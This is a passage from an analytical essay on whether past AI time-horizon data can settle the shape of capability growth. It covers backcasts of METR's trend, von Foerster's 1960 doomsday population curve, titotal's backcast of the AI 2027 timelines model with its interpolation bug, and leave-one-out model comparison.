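The size of the miss also depends on which old model is used. METR estimates 3.6 minutes for GPT-4 1106, released in November 2023, which is almost the same as for the March version. The 89-day backcast for November is 55 seconds, a miss of 2.0 doublings, compared with 4.6 for March. More than half of the March miss therefore comes from the eight months between the two releases, when the measured horizon hardly changed.

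### What the 89-day miss leaves open

The miss shows that horizons did not double every 89 days all the way from GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.5. They doubled 6.5 times in 986 days, or once every 151 days on average. But two points determine only the average, and quite different growth paths could connect them.

In one possible history, the horizon doubled every 151 days throughout. In another, it stayed at 3.5 minutes until a structural break in late April 2024, then doubled every 89 days. A smooth superexponential curve also fits. If the doubling after Claude Opus 4.5 takes 89 days and each doubling takes 12.5% less time than the one before, the horizon in March 2023 is exactly 3.5 minutes. One year after Claude Opus 4.5, the three curves give horizons of 28, 93 and 230 hours respectively, and the superexponential curve becomes infinite in the autumn of 2027.

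Kwa and colleagues suggest that a break in the trend could have come when companies began using reinforcement learning to train models to finish tasks that take many steps. In reinforcement learning, a model learns from whether its attempts succeed. They think this change is more likely than not to raise the growth rate, but it could also have been a one-time gain, with growth slowing once the easy improvements run out. *METR Time Horizons Now 10x/Year* takes the second view, holding that growth rose from about threefold a year before 2024 to about tenfold, and will probably slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning makes up a sizable part of spending on compute. If that is right, the fast rate was real, and the backcast fails only because it extends that rate back to a period when it did not apply.

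Some of the miss also comes from the choice of tasks. On METR's original suite, the doubling time since 2024 is 109 days, and the horizons are 289 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 5.4 minutes for GPT-4. With these figures, the same calculation puts GPT-4's horizon at 33 seconds, a miss of 3.3 doublings instead of 4.6.

### METR's retrodiction

METR ran a retrodiction in its original paper because Kwa and colleagues did not trust their first trend line. In exploratory work, they had measured nine models released in 2023 and 2024 on two sets of longer tasks, HCAST and RE-Bench. The horizon doubled about every six months. But only two of the models were from 2023, the data covered two years and five doublings, and the error bars were very wide. When they kept only the models from 2024, the doubling time fell to about three months. They concluded that extrapolations from these data would not be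 robust.

Testing older models required shorter tasks. The existing tasks all took a person at least a minute, and GPT-3 solved none of them, while GPT-3.5 solved about 1%. The researchers therefore wrote 66 single-step tasks, named SWAA, that take a person one to 30 seconds. They tested GPT-2 on these tasks, along with close substitutes for the original GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, which OpenAI no longer offered. GPT-2 succeeded on 40% of the short tasks, the GPT-3 substitute on 65% and the GPT-3.5 substitute on 95%.

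The next step is to compare two growth rates. The doubling time is 172 days for models from 2023 to 2025, without the short tasks, and 207 days for all models since 2019, with the short tasks. The recent rate is thus about 20% faster. According to the paper, the trends agree because the difference is within the margin of error. The 172-day figure does lie inside the 95% interval for the longer series.

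Two growth rates can agree within their margins of error and still give different estimates when extended over several years. GPT-2 appeared in February 2019, about four years before GPT-4. Extrapolating back from the original estimate of GPT-4's time horizon, 5.4 minutes, a 207-day doubling time gives GPT-2 a horizon of 2.2 seconds, and a 172-day doubling time gives 0.8 seconds. METR's estimate is two seconds. The faster rate's result is too low by 1.3 doublings, which is tolerable given how uncertain GPT-2's horizon is. Accelerating growth would produce an error in this direction, because a recent rate would be too fast for earlier years and make old models look worse than they were.

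A later cutoff would have given a much worse result. GPT-4o, released in May 2024, had a horizon of about nine minutes on the original tasks. Counting back from GPT-4o at one doubling every three months would date systems with a two-second horizon to the spring of 2022, three years after GPT-2.

METR's retrodiction has one real strength: the researchers saw the recent trend before they had measured any of the older models, so they could not have adjusted it to match. The comparison is weaker than it looks because the 207-day line includes the same 2023–2025 models as the 172-day line, so the two would partly agree however the older models had performed. A stricter version would test the recent line only against GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5.

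METR also backcast only an exponential trend. A mildly superexponential curve fitted to the same recent models would have had longer doubling times before 2023, and might have predicted GPT-2's performance as well or better. The check is therefore evidence that the trend did not change drastically around 2023, but it is much weaker evidence about whether growth was exponential or mildly superexponential.

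### Reading a bad result

The most direct explanation for a large miss is that the model is wrong about the past and is therefore not a sound basis for forecasting. This inference holds if the model assumes the same rule for both periods, as the shrinking-doublings curve does.

A backcast can also miss because the code is wrong. In the *AI 2027* timelines model, for example, the programmed equation differed from the one in the write-up. Running backcasts before publishing a forecast can help catch such errors, because an error that looks harmless over two future years can produce absurd values over six past ones. Calculating a few values by hand will often show whether the fault is in the program or the equation.

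A backcast can also fail because the trend changed, so that the growth model is right about the present but the past followed different rules. In that case, the backcast's errors should stay about the same size back to the date of the change and then grow steadily. The 89-day backcast from Claude Opus 4.5 roughly fits this pattern. It misses the three 2025 models GPT-5, o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet by about 0.7 to 1.1 doublings, GPT-4 1106 by 2.0 and the first GPT-4 by 4.6. But a smooth bend in the trend would produce a similar pattern, and there are too few AI models to tell the two apart by eye.

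Forecasters who explain every bad backcast as a change of regime have a model that no past data can contradict. The explanation is more convincing when the change has a cause that someone can date independently, such as the start of a new training method. A change of regime also weakens the forecast, because a trend that changed once can change again.

### How much a good result is worth

Bayes' rule gives the size of the update. In odds form,

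$$\frac{P(S \mid D)}{P(E \mid D)} = \frac{P(S)}{P(E)} \times \frac{P(D \mid S)}{P(D \mid E)}$$

where $S$ is superexponential growth, $E$ is exponential growth and $D$ is the past data. The last fraction is the likelihood ratio, which measures how much better one hypothesis predicts the data than the other.

Suppose a forecaster starts with a 45% probability of superexponential growth, the weight it had in the original *AI 2027* model, and for simplicity gives the other 55% to exponential growth. The prior odds are 45 to 55, or 0.82. If the past data are twice as likely under the superexponential curve, the odds rise to 1.64, which is a probability of 62%. To reach 90%, the data would have to be 11 times as likely. If both curves fit the past equally well, the probability stays at 45%, even if the fit is very close.

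A forecaster who fitted the curve's parameters to past data should also use a smaller likelihood ratio than the fit suggests. Suppose the best-fitting value of $\alpha$, the fraction by which each doubling time shrinks, makes the data 20 times as likely as the exponential does. Using that ratio directly would raise the probability of superexponential growth from 45% to 94%. But if the forecaster had considered ten values of $\alpha$ equally plausible beforehand, and the other nine make the data practically impossible, the likelihood of superexponential growth is the average over all ten. That average is only twice the exponential's likelihood, so the probability is again 62%. More general statistical penalties for extra parameters rest on the same idea.

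The GPT-4 backcast gives a rough estimate of a real likelihood ratio. If the intervals for GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5 reflect independent, normally distributed errors, the standard deviation of the gap between them is about 0.76 doublings. A miss of 1.0 doublings is then 2.8 times as likely as a miss of 1.5, which favors the 131-day rate over the 196-day rate by that factor. Even this factor overstates the evidence, because both fits already included GPT-4 and the backcast would count it a second time.

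### A curve that fitted two thousand years

The best-known case of a superexponential curve with an excellent fit to the past concerns population. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, started from ordinary exponential growth, where each person adds the same amount to the population per year on average. They argued that humans communicate and cooperate, so a larger population might be better at overcoming hazards and might grow faster per person. They made growth per person proportional to a power of the population $N$, which leads to

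$$N = \frac{K}{(t_0 - t)^k}$$

This equation has the same form as the time-horizon curves with a singularity, and $t_0$ is the date at which population becomes infinite. A least-squares fit to 24 estimates of world population between the time of Christ and 1958 gave $k = 0.990$ and $t_0 = 2026.87$, or 13 November 2026, with an uncertainty of 5.5 years in the date. Because $k$ is so close to 1, the curve is nearly a plain hyperbola. It typically deviated from the data by about 7%, or a tenth of a doubling.

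The paper includes a kind of rolling-origin test. Von Foerster and colleagues say that Charlemagne, with the population evidence available to him, could have predicted the date when population would become infinite to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. Those errors are between a seventh and a quarter of the time then remaining. But the predicted date was still in the future in 1960, so they could compare the earlier predictions only with their own. The test shows that the estimated date stayed fairly stable as data accumulated, but not whether population would keep following the curve.

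Von Foerster and his colleagues also ran their population curve backwards beyond their data, for fun. It gives 200,000 people a million years ago and a single first human about 200 billion years ago. Estimates at the time put the age of the universe at around 24 billion years. They replied that their assumption about communication loses its meaning so far back, which amounts to saying that a different growth regime applied then.

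The forecast did well for three decades. The historian Alan MacEachern, cited in Último Segundo's *Estudo de 1960 previu o fim do mundo em 13 de novembro* (2026), found it more accurate than most demographers' projections in the 1970s and 1980s. In 1987, Umpleby published a check in *Science* titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". MacEachern dates the divergence to about 1993, but Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, reports that the population was still above the forecast in 1994. The gap then widened quickly. The formula gives almost 27 billion people for 2020, when there were fewer than 8 billion, so it was too high by about 1.8 doublings.

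The forecast had begun to fail long before the population totals showed it. According to the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen, also cited by Último Segundo, the growth rate peaked in the early 1960s, just after the paper appeared, though nobody knew it then. The demographer Dean Spears adds that the authors had misread the cause of the boom, which was falling mortality, especially among children. Death rates could not keep falling at the same pace, and families then began to have fewer children. The 24 estimates of total population did not reveal the cause of the boom or the coming slowdown.

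The forecast assumed that the population would keep growing as it had for two millennia, and Time's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* (1960) reported that von Foerster did not literally expect an infinite population. He wanted to draw attention to the need for population control, which the paper said would require cutting the birth rate to about half. The birth rate is now slightly less than half its 1960 level, according to IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026).

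The fit determines the date of the singularity less precisely than the 5.5-year uncertainty suggests. The formula still matches the data reasonably well by eye when the singularity is moved to about 2100 and $k$ is raised to 1.17, according to *End of the world in 2026?*, an interactive page where readers can change the parameters.

### World output and random shocks

Von Foerster's curve gives one value for each year, so any deviation counts as error. Roodman (2026), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, includes chance in the growth process. He models gross world product, the total output of the world economy, from 10,000 BCE or earlier as one path of a stochastic diffusion, a process with an average tendency and continual random shocks. Such a model predicts a distribution for each observation. Finding the percentile of that distribution at which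 the observation falls checks the model point by point while accounting for the expected scatter.

Roodman reports that after he fitted the model, most observations fell between the 40th and 60th percentiles. In the fitted model, an explosion of output is almost inevitable, with a median date of 2047.

A well-calibrated model would have only about a fifth of its observations in the middle fifth of its predictions. When most of them land there, the predicted distributions are wider than the actual scatter, which makes them hard to contradict. One possible reason is that reconstructions of ancient output are smoother than the real output was. Percentiles computed after estimation also measure how well a model fits the data, whereas a rolling-origin test would measure how well it predicts each point from earlier data alone.

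Rival models also account for the same history. A colleague's reply, *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth*, says that the most plausible growth models have diminishing returns to the search for new ideas, so steady economic growth requires an exponentially growing population. These models also produced superexponential growth while higher output led to more people, and more people to more ideas. They stop producing it once that loop breaks, which is why they are consistent with growth not having risen since 1880. Roodman's model gives a 50% chance that world output will be growing by at least 30% a year by 2043, but in the rival models such growth depends on whether something restores the loop.

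A commenter on *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, Roodman's 2020 essay, recalls that the economist Michael Kremer found population growth roughly proportional to a power of population size as far back as a million years. The relationship held until a couple of centuries ago, then failed as people stopped having more children when their incomes rose. The commenter thinks models of early growth usually break down this way.

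In an earlier draft, Roodman (2020) cautiously concluded that the fit suggests the human system is unstable more than it suggests that growth is destined to rise. If the model includes natural resources that run out, the explosion turns into a collapse. Kwa and colleagues considered a model like Roodman's for time horizons and decided against it. They accepted that wide uncertainty may be appropriate for a long-term forecast, but discussed possible changes in the trend in words instead of building them into the curve.

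## The AI 2027 timelines model run backwards

Kwa and colleagues left possible changes in trend out of their curve, but Lifland and Jurkovic included them in the forecasting model behind *AI 2027*. In June 2025, titotal ran that model backwards and got results that made little sense. Lifland and Jurkovic later traced the problem to a mistake in their code. Correcting the mistake made their superexponential curve fit the past better and their exponential curve fit worse.

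### The April 2025 model

The model extends METR's 80% time horizons until they are long enough for a superhuman coder. The full definition of that milestone requires a company to be able to run 30 times as many AI agents as it has human research engineers, using 5% of its compute, with each agent finishing coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer.

Lifland and Jurkovic made separate estimates for several of the inputs. The table gives their medians, with 80% intervals in brackets. Task lengths are in working time, so a year is 2,000 hours.

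| Input | Lifland | Jurkovic |
|---|---|---|
| Starting 80% horizon | 15 minutes | 15 minutes |
| First doubling | 4.5 months (2.5–9) | 4.5 months (2.5–9) |
| Horizon a superhuman coder needs | 10 years (1 month–1,200 years) | 1.5 months (16 hours–2 years) |
| Chance of exponential growth | 45% | 50% |
| Chance of superexponential growth | 45% | 40% |
| Chance of subexponential growth | 10% | 10% |
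| Extra time to make the AI fast and cheap | 4 months (0.5–30) | 4 months (0.5–30) |
| Lead of internal over released models | 1.2 months (0.25–6) | 1.2 months (0.25–6) |
| Progress multiplier once the coder exists | 8.5 (2.5–40) | 5.5 (2–20) |

They differ most on the required horizon. A six-month horizon on real work, timed against the best engineers, seemed about right for a superhuman coder. Lifland raised the figure to ten years for METR's tasks because they are tidier than real work and METR times them with less expert people.

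The program then runs thousands of simulations, each in four steps:

1. Draw a value for each uncertain input, and pick a growth curve according to the weights.
2. Work out how many months of progress, at the 2024 pace, the curve needs to get from 15 minutes to the required horizon, and add the time to make the AI fast and cheap.
3. Convert those months into calendar time, letting AI speed up research along the way.
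4. Subtract the lead that internal models have over released ones.

For example, Jurkovic's median requirement of 1.5 months is 250 hours, which is ten doublings above 15 minutes. Those doublings take 45 months of progress at the 2024 pace on the exponential curve and 29 months on the superexponential one. Adding four months for speed and cost gives totals of 49 and 33 months.

The conversion in step 3 applies to every growth curve. It uses the AI R&D progress multiplier, which is how many times faster algorithmic research goes with AI help than without it. The multiplier starts at about 1.1, based on Jurkovic's estimate of AI's help so far, and ends at the value in the table's last row. In between, the code used

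$$m(x) = m_0\left(\frac{m_f}{m_0}\right)^{x}$$

where $m_0$ and $m_f$ are the starting and final multipliers and $x$ is the share of the required progress completed so far. The overall pace of AI progress is the average of $m$ and the constant 1 for compute. With Lifland's inputs, the median date for a superhuman coder came out as August 2027.

### What titotal found

The simulation moves forward one day at a time. To run it backwards, titotal made the time step negative. The overall pace starts at 1.05, so the first backward day removes 1.05 days of progress. This makes $x$ slightly negative and $m$ slightly smaller, so the next day removes slightly less, and so on.

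By 2022, the pace had fallen to around 0.6. That would make AI progress 66% faster in 2025 than in 2022, while Jurkovic estimated the help from AI tools at 3% to 30%. The comparison understates the problem because the 0.6 includes compute at a constant 1, so the multiplier for algorithmic research alone must have been about 0.2. Taken literally, that multiplier means AI made researchers in 2022 five times slower than they would have been without it.

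titotal suspected that the authors had set the starting multiplier to 1.1 and assumed this was enough to match their estimate. But the formula depends on ratios, and nothing in it stops $m$ from falling below 1 in the past. To get 1.1 in 2025 and 1 in 2022 from the same formula, titotal calculated, the final multiplier would have to be 1.17, which is hardly any speed-up at all.

The backcast time horizons were also wrong. The superexponential curve implies slow growth in the past, so horizons halve too few times between 2025 and the early models, which makes those models look far too capable. titotal concluded that this curve did not match the historical data at all, and that the exponential was closer but not a strong fit. The AI Futures Project repeated the backcast with Lifland's inputs, using typical runs from the full simulation as well as median values, and reached the same conclusion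 about both curves.

Commentators disagreed about whether a forecast should have to pass this test. titotal argued that 2025 is not a special date, so starting the model in 2022 should give the same answer about how fast research was going. The forecasters also believed that some speed-up had already happened, and a correct model would show it. thezvi, in *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, accepted the point about the research speed multiplier as technically correct but saw less reason for the model to match past time horizons. On this view, the superexponential curves describe something that starts in the future, so they shouldn't be expected to fit the past unless the forecasters designed them to.

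That defense works for a curve that becomes superexponential at some later threshold, but the April 2025 model had no such threshold. In its superexponential runs, doubling times were already shrinking at a 15-minute horizon, and the AI Futures Project's reply to the nanosecond objection implies a doubling time at every earlier horizon too. thezvi suggested phasing in the acceleration once horizons reach minutes, which would make the model more plausible at very short horizons but leave less past data to test it against.

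### The interpolation error

The authors had meant to interpolate something slightly different. Lifland thought it about equally hard to go from any speed-up to one twice as large, whether from 5% to 10% or from 50% to 100%. The quantity that should grow exponentially is therefore the speed-up itself, which is the multiplier minus one:

$$m(x) = 1 + (m_0 - 1)\left(\frac{m_f - 1}{m_0 - 1}\right)^{x}$$

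The published code left out the subtraction and the addition. With Lifland's values of 1.1 and 8.5, the two formulas agree only at the start and the end.

| Share of progress completed | Multiplier in the published code | Intended multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| −50% | 0.40 | 1.01 |
| 0% | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| 25% | 1.83 | 1.29 |
| 50% | 3.06 | 1.87 |
| 75% | 5.10 | 3.55 |
| 100% | 8.50 | 8.50 |

Further back in time, the intended multiplier approaches 1, because AI contributes less and human research continues at its normal speed, whereas the published multiplier approaches 0. In the forward forecast, the published multiplier is too high until the superhuman coder arrives, so the predicted date was too early. Lifland and Jurkovic estimate that this moved the median date by about nine months. A hand calculation roughly agrees. With Lifland's inputs, the median requirement is about 60 months of progress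 at the 2024 pace, which takes 31 calendar months with the published formula and 39 with the intended one.

Changing a formula after it fails a backcast can look like fitting the model to the test. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that its original write-ups were too imprecise to prove what Lifland had intended. Its best evidence of his intent is that the original code stored each multiplier as its value minus one, an odd choice if he planned to interpolate the multiplier itself. The intended formula is also the only one of the two that fits the multiplier's definition. The multiplier compares research with AI to research without it, so it should not fall below 1 just because AI was once less useful.

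### The repaired backcast

The AI Futures Project collected six people's estimates of the multiplier for earlier models before looking at what the corrected formula implied about the past. The six were Lifland, Jurkovic, their *AI 2027* co-author Daniel Kokotajlo and three research trainees working with the project. The project combined their answers into 1.09 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 1.0008 for GPT-3, and set GPT-2 at exactly 1. The corrected curve did not pass through every estimate, but the project judged the differences to be within the estimates' uncertainty.

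The corrected model closely matches the estimates for GPT-3. A curve that reaches 1.09 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 8.5 after another 60 months gives about 1.0013 for mid-2020. Some of this agreement is expected, because the corrected formula can't go below 1 and the estimators knew that early models had helped researchers very little. The six estimates are also judgements, half of them by *AI 2027* authors. The comparison shows that the corrected model, unlike the published one, agrees with its authors' beliefs about the past, but it doesn't independently measure how much AI had helped.

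The project also drew the curve through the estimates for GPT-3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet and extended it forwards. After sixty months, it reaches a multiplier of about 14, well inside Lifland's interval of 2.5 to 40. But this result depends on the tiny speed-up estimated for GPT-3. If the estimators had put it at 0.2% instead of 0.08%, a difference nobody could have measured, the curve would reach only about 6.

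Time horizons are a better test because METR measured them. The table below uses Jurkovic's median inputs and starts from a horizon of 15 minutes in April 2025. GPT-3.5 was released about three years before that, and GPT-3 about five years before. Their 80% horizons are about 8 seconds and 2 seconds, according to titotal. The numbers in brackets show how many doublings each backcast is off by.

| Curve | Spring 2022 (measured: 8 seconds) | Spring 2020 (measured: 2 seconds) |
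|---|---|---|
| Superexponential, published code | 37 seconds (+2.2) | 11 seconds (+2.5) |
| Superexponential, corrected | 18 seconds (+1.2) | 3.3 seconds (+0.7) |
| Exponential, published code | 9 seconds (+0.1) | 0.8 seconds (−1.4) |
| Exponential, corrected | 3.2 seconds (−1.3) | 0.08 seconds (−4.7) |

The AI Futures Project found the same reversal in its own plots. The error had made past progress look slower in the backcasts, which worsened the superexponential curve's fit and improved that of the exponential, whose 4.5-month doubling time was too fast for the early years. After the correction, the exponential fitted the three earliest models much worse but fitted models from 2024 onwards better.

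The project says that the good superexponential fit was largely luck. Nobody had backcast the model before publishing it, and the project believes that doing so would have exposed the error. Nobody had tuned the 10% rule to make the backcast work, so the fit isn't simply a product of overfitting. But there was also no strong reason for choosing 10%, and a fit to a handful of noisy points provides little.

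The repaired backcast also does not show that growth was superexponential. The exponential fails because its doubling time is too short, and a slower exponential does much better. By December 2025 the project had raised its median doubling time to between 5.5 and 6 months. At 5.75 months, an exponential gives 12 seconds for spring 2022 and 0.7 seconds for spring 2020, missing by +0.5 and −1.6. On these two models, it does about as well as the corrected superexponential.

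titotal's backcast therefore established that the published program was wrong, and in a way that affected its forecasts. It did not establish that shrinking doublings are inconsistent with METR's data, because much of the misfit came from the speed-up formula and not from the growth curve. The authors, for their part, showed that their intended model is compatible with the past, which is a much weaker claim than that the past supports it.

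### How far the forecast moved

Correcting the interpolation was one of several changes to the model, and the others had a larger combined effect. The table shows Lifland's median date for a superhuman coder as the changes accumulated.

| Version | Median date |
|---|---|
| Original model, April 2025 | August 2027 |
| Lifland's May 2025 update | February 2029 |
| May update with the interpolation corrected | November 2029 |

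Of the 27-month shift, nine months come from the interpolation and 18 from the May update. Peter Johnson, another outside critic, suggested or inspired all of the update's changes. The largest, a better treatment of diminishing returns, added about 13 months on its own. Under it, each further step of software progress requires doubling total research effort. Letting the chance of superexponential growth rise with the horizon, instead of fixing it at the start, added about five months. Including uncertainty about how much of AI progress comes from software added about three, and the remaining changes made a difference of a month or less. These figures, which Lifland and Jurkovic give as approximate, do not add up exactly because each comes from a separate batch of 5,000 simulations.

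The estimated chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. The AI Futures Project considers revisions of this size normal in a young field, and thinks a 30% chance still makes 2027 worth preparing for. It paid titotal and Johnson $500 each. Before the error was found, thezvi had similarly concluded that the criticisms changed the likely dates but not the basic story.

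A backcast would probably not have caught the largest of these problems, because diminishing returns matter most once AI adds a lot of research effort, and it added very little before 2025. The error in the speed-up formula was easier to catch because the formula gave an impossible value for a period that people remembered.

The AI Futures Project released a successor model at the end of December 2025. It forecast full automation of coding about three to five years later than the old model had, in significant part because the project now expected AI to speed up research less before that point.

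### Leaving out GPT-2 and GPT-3

The graph of past horizons on the *AI 2027* website began with GPT-3.5. When titotal asked why the two oldest models in METR's data were missing, the *AI 2027* team answered that their horizons were too short to be meaningful. titotal found it hard to see why that would rule out GPT-3's 2 seconds but not GPT-3.5's 8 seconds, and pointed out that the drawn curve looked worse with the two models restored.

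The AI Futures Project later gave a fuller defense. METR's estimates for the oldest models depend on very short single-step tasks, which the project considers different in kind from longer ones. It also finds an 80% horizon of 2 seconds for GPT-3 intuitively wrong, and would put the figure at essentially zero. It therefore gives much less weight to models before GPT-3.5, and somewhat less to GPT-3.5.

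There are reasonable grounds for distrusting those early points, but by doubting them the AI 2027 forecasters weaken their own best backcast, and by insisting on including them titotal strengthens it. Neither side spelled this out. After the correction, the superexponential curve has its clearest advantage over the 4.5-month exponential on the earliest models. Removing GPT-3 from the table of misses removes the exponential's error of 4.7 doublings and leaves the two curves about equally far from GPT-3.5, on opposite sides. And if GPT-3's horizon really was close to zero, the superexponential curve's 3.3 seconds is much too high.

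Comparability was also a problem when titotal ran the other AI 2027 timelines model, which Lifland preferred, backwards. That model starts from the date when AI matches the best humans on RE-Bench, METR's set of research-engineering tasks, then extends the horizon and adds estimates for the remaining obstacles. With Lifland's inputs, its superexponential curve was roughly in the right region and its exponential curve was far from the data. However, the model bases horizons on the time top experts would take, while METR bases them on the time taken by less expert people, who are slower. The AI Futures Project estimates that a fair comparison would raise both curves by a factor of perhaps five, or 2.3 doublings. The superexponential curve would then fit recent AI models better and those before 2023 worse, and the exponential would still fit poorly.

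### A graph that the model did not produce

The curve on the website's graph did not come from the forecasting model. Lifland confirmed to titotal that it was only meant to give a rough sense of the model. The caption described each doubling as 15% easier than the last, but the model used 10%. An early version of the graph also put Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 30 minutes instead of 15.

titotal noticed that the curve did not follow its own caption either. It took about a year and a half to go from 8 to 16 seconds, and only about a year to go from 16 to 30, a drop of a third. The cause was the mistaken use of the horizon's logarithm in the code, which the authors found well after titotal's critique.

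This mattered more because the graph was treated as more than an illustration. Scott Alexander, who wrote the text of the *AI 2027* scenario, presented the graph as the project's prediction. Kokotajlo posted that a new model's result was consistent with it, while warning that it was far too early to call. Readers who judged the forecast by how well new models matched the graph were therefore using a curve that the forecast had not produced.

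When titotal prompted him, Lifland compared the line with simulations that reached a superhuman coder in March 2027, the date in the scenario, and agreed that the line was not representative. It rose faster through 2025 than nearly all of the simulations before ending up in a similar place. A line drawn as the caption described would have fallen well within the range of the simulations. Lifland had intended to plot a real simulation but ran out of time.

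The AI Futures Project apologized for the bug but argues that the graph understated its case. The model's typical run had lower horizons in 2025 than the line did, so new AI models that matched the line were ahead of the forecast. That is a fair point about the direction of the evidence, but the project also accepts that the evidence was minor and mostly concerned how fast horizons were doubling, not whether the doublings were getting shorter. The same results would also have supported an exponential with a 4.5-month doubling time.

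### How the past shaped the successor model

The AI Futures Project considered past data before publishing its next model. It wanted a curve that becomes infinite at a finite amount of effective compute, roughly matches the modelers' intuitions, is roughly consistent with past data and agrees with what other trends suggest. It warned against fitting the curve too closely to so few unreliable data points. It also accounted for changes in the growth rate of effective compute over the previous six years, whereas the repaired backcast had assumed a constant rate.

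The growth factor $d$ came largely from Lifland's estimates of how hard different jumps in horizon would be, which he made without knowing what they implied for $d$. Comparing the jump from one to four hours with the jump from one to four weeks gave a $d$ of about 0.93, which means the jump in weeks takes roughly two thirds as much progress as the jump in hours. Comparing the jump from one to four weeks with the jump from one to four years gave about 0.7, which means the jump in years takes about an eighth as much progress as the jump in weeks.

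The project chose a median of 0.92 for $d$, rejecting 0.7 partly because it backcast poorly and partly because it seemed too aggressive next to other trends. The formula requires one value of $d$ at every horizon length, and the poor backcast is a sound objection to using 0.7 throughout. But Lifland's estimate of 0.7 applied only to horizons of weeks and longer, which no model in the historical data had reached, so the backcast doesn't test that estimate.

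The choice greatly affects the forecast. Suppose the horizon starts at 15 minutes, the first doubling takes 4.5 months, and $d$ is 0.92 until the horizon reaches one working week. If $d$ then stays at 0.92, the horizon becomes infinite about 31 months after reaching a week. If $d$ drops to 0.7, it becomes infinite after about eight months. The two cases are identical until the horizon reaches a week, so no backcast can distinguish them before then.

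## Why a few data points cannot settle the shape

Even when rival curves imply different pasts, the differences can be too small to see in a short, noisy series. This is the case for the shrinking-doublings curve and the quadratic, which titotal fitted to METR's 80% horizons for only 11 AI models. The table shows what the fitted parameters imply.

| Years from start | Shrinking doublings | Quadratic | Gap in doublings |
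|---|---|---|---|
| −6 | 0.77 seconds | 0.83 seconds | 0.1 |
| −4 | 4.0 seconds | 4.2 seconds | 0.1 |
| −2 | 33 seconds | 37 seconds | 0.2 |
| 0 | 9.5 minutes | 9.5 minutes | 0 |
| +2 | 15 hours | 4.2 hours | 1.8 |
| +3 | 680 hours | 27 hours | 4.7 |
| +4 | about 800 working years | 197 hours | 13 |
| +5 | already infinite | about 10 working months | infinite |

Over the six years before the start, the curves differ by at most a fifth of a doubling. METR's error bars are several times wider than that, so no plausible improvement in measuring the old models would distinguish the curves. Three years after the start, the curves differ by a factor of 25.

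titotal then drew six curves to show how many futures someone could defend with the same data. The dates below are when each curve reaches the horizon that Jurkovic or Lifland required for a superhuman coder, 1.5 months and ten years respectively.

| Curve | Argument for it | Jurkovic's threshold | Lifland's threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each doubling 20% shorter | The recent pace is real, and the oldest models don't count | mid-2026 | mid-2026 |
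| *AI 2027*, Jurkovic's inputs | Doublings shrink by 10% and AI speeds up research | mid-2026 | end of 2026 |
| Fast exponential | The 2024–2025 pace is the new normal | mid-2027 | mid-2029 |
| Quadratic | Growth has been speeding up gently all along | mid-2029 | mid-2031 |
| METR's exponential | The long-run trend continues | 2031 | 2035 |
| Logistic | The recent gains run out at ten hours | never | never |

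titotal was writing in June 2025, so the range ran from less than a year to ten years to never. titotal endorses none of the six and does not consider them equally likely. They also don't fit equally well in the same sense. The first and third need a reason to ignore the early models, whereas the quadratic and METR's exponential use the whole series. Some of the spread therefore comes from choosing which points to believe, and a forecaster who accepted all 11 could drop some of the curves. But the quadratic and METR's exponential would both survive, and they are four years apart on Lifland's threshold.

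### Why a closer fit can mean a worse forecast

A forecaster can always get a closer fit by adding parameters. A polynomial with 11 parameters passes exactly through 11 points, so it fits their measurement errors too, and it usually predicts values far from anything sensible just outside the data. This is called overfitting. The extra parameters fit random variation in one sample that will not recur in the next.

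titotal made this a general objection to the *AI 2027* timelines model, counting nine parameters in the full time-horizon version and about five more in the version that Lifland preferred. The objection needs a qualification. Lifland and Jurkovic set most of those parameters by judgement, and a parameter that nobody fitted to the data can't overfit them. It gets no support from them either, so the forecast is then only as good as the judgements.

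To compare curves with different numbers of parameters fairly, statisticians score them on data left out of the fit. Vehtari, Gelman and Gabry (2015), in *Practical Bayesian model evaluation using leave-one-out cross-validation and WAIC*, describe the version that later analysts applied to METR's data:

1. Remove one observation and fit the statistical model to the rest.
2. Work out what probability the fitted model gives to the removed observation, and take the logarithm.
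3. Put the observation back, remove the next one, and continue through the whole dataset.
4. Add up the logarithms.

In symbols, the leave-one-out score is

$$\text{elpd}_{\text{loo}} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(y_i \mid y_{-i})$$

where $y_i$ is one observation and $y_{-i}$ is all the others. The abbreviation stands for expected log predictive density, and a higher score is better. Replacing $y_{-i}$ with the full dataset would give an in-sample score, which is too optimistic because each observation has helped to shape the curve that predicts it. The gap between the two scores serves as an effective number of parameters, although Vehtari and colleagues warn against reading too much into it.

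As a rule of thumb, when the scatter is independent and of known size, adding a useless parameter raises the in-sample score by about half a point on average and lowers the expected score on fresh data by about the same amount. So a superexponential curve that fits half a point better than an exponential has improved no more than a useless extra parameter would be expected to improve it.

The score is uncertain because it comes from one finite dataset. Sivula, Magnusson and colleagues (2020), in *Uncertainty in Bayesian Leave-One-Out Cross-Validation Based Model Comparison*, simulated many datasets from known processes to compare the estimated difference between two statistical models with the true one. The usual standard error for that difference was often too small. It was unreliable when the two models made similar predictions, when outliers made both fit the data poorly, and when observations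 were few. They conclude that the method can't reliably detect small differences in a small dataset. A comparison of growth curves on METR's series has at least two of these problems, since the curves nearly coincide over the data and the series includes few AI models.

Leaving out one point at a time is also a poor test of forecasting, because it mostly tests whether a curve can fill a gap between known points. If the analyst removes an AI model from mid-2024, the models before and after it stay in the data, and almost any smooth curve will pass close to the missing point. A rolling-origin test avoids this problem by fitting the curve only to earlier models and predicting later ones, but that leaves even fewer points for each fit.

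### A Bayesian reanalysis of METR's tasks

The fullest comparison of shapes so far is by Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*. Instead of estimating horizons first and then fitting a trend to them, as METR does, Moss used a single statistical model of every task result, borrowed from educational testing. There, examiners have to estimate how able each student is from a set of questions that vary in difficulty. The probability that AI model $j$ succeeds at task $i$ is

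$$p_{ij} = \sigma\big(a_i(\theta_j - b_i)\big)$$

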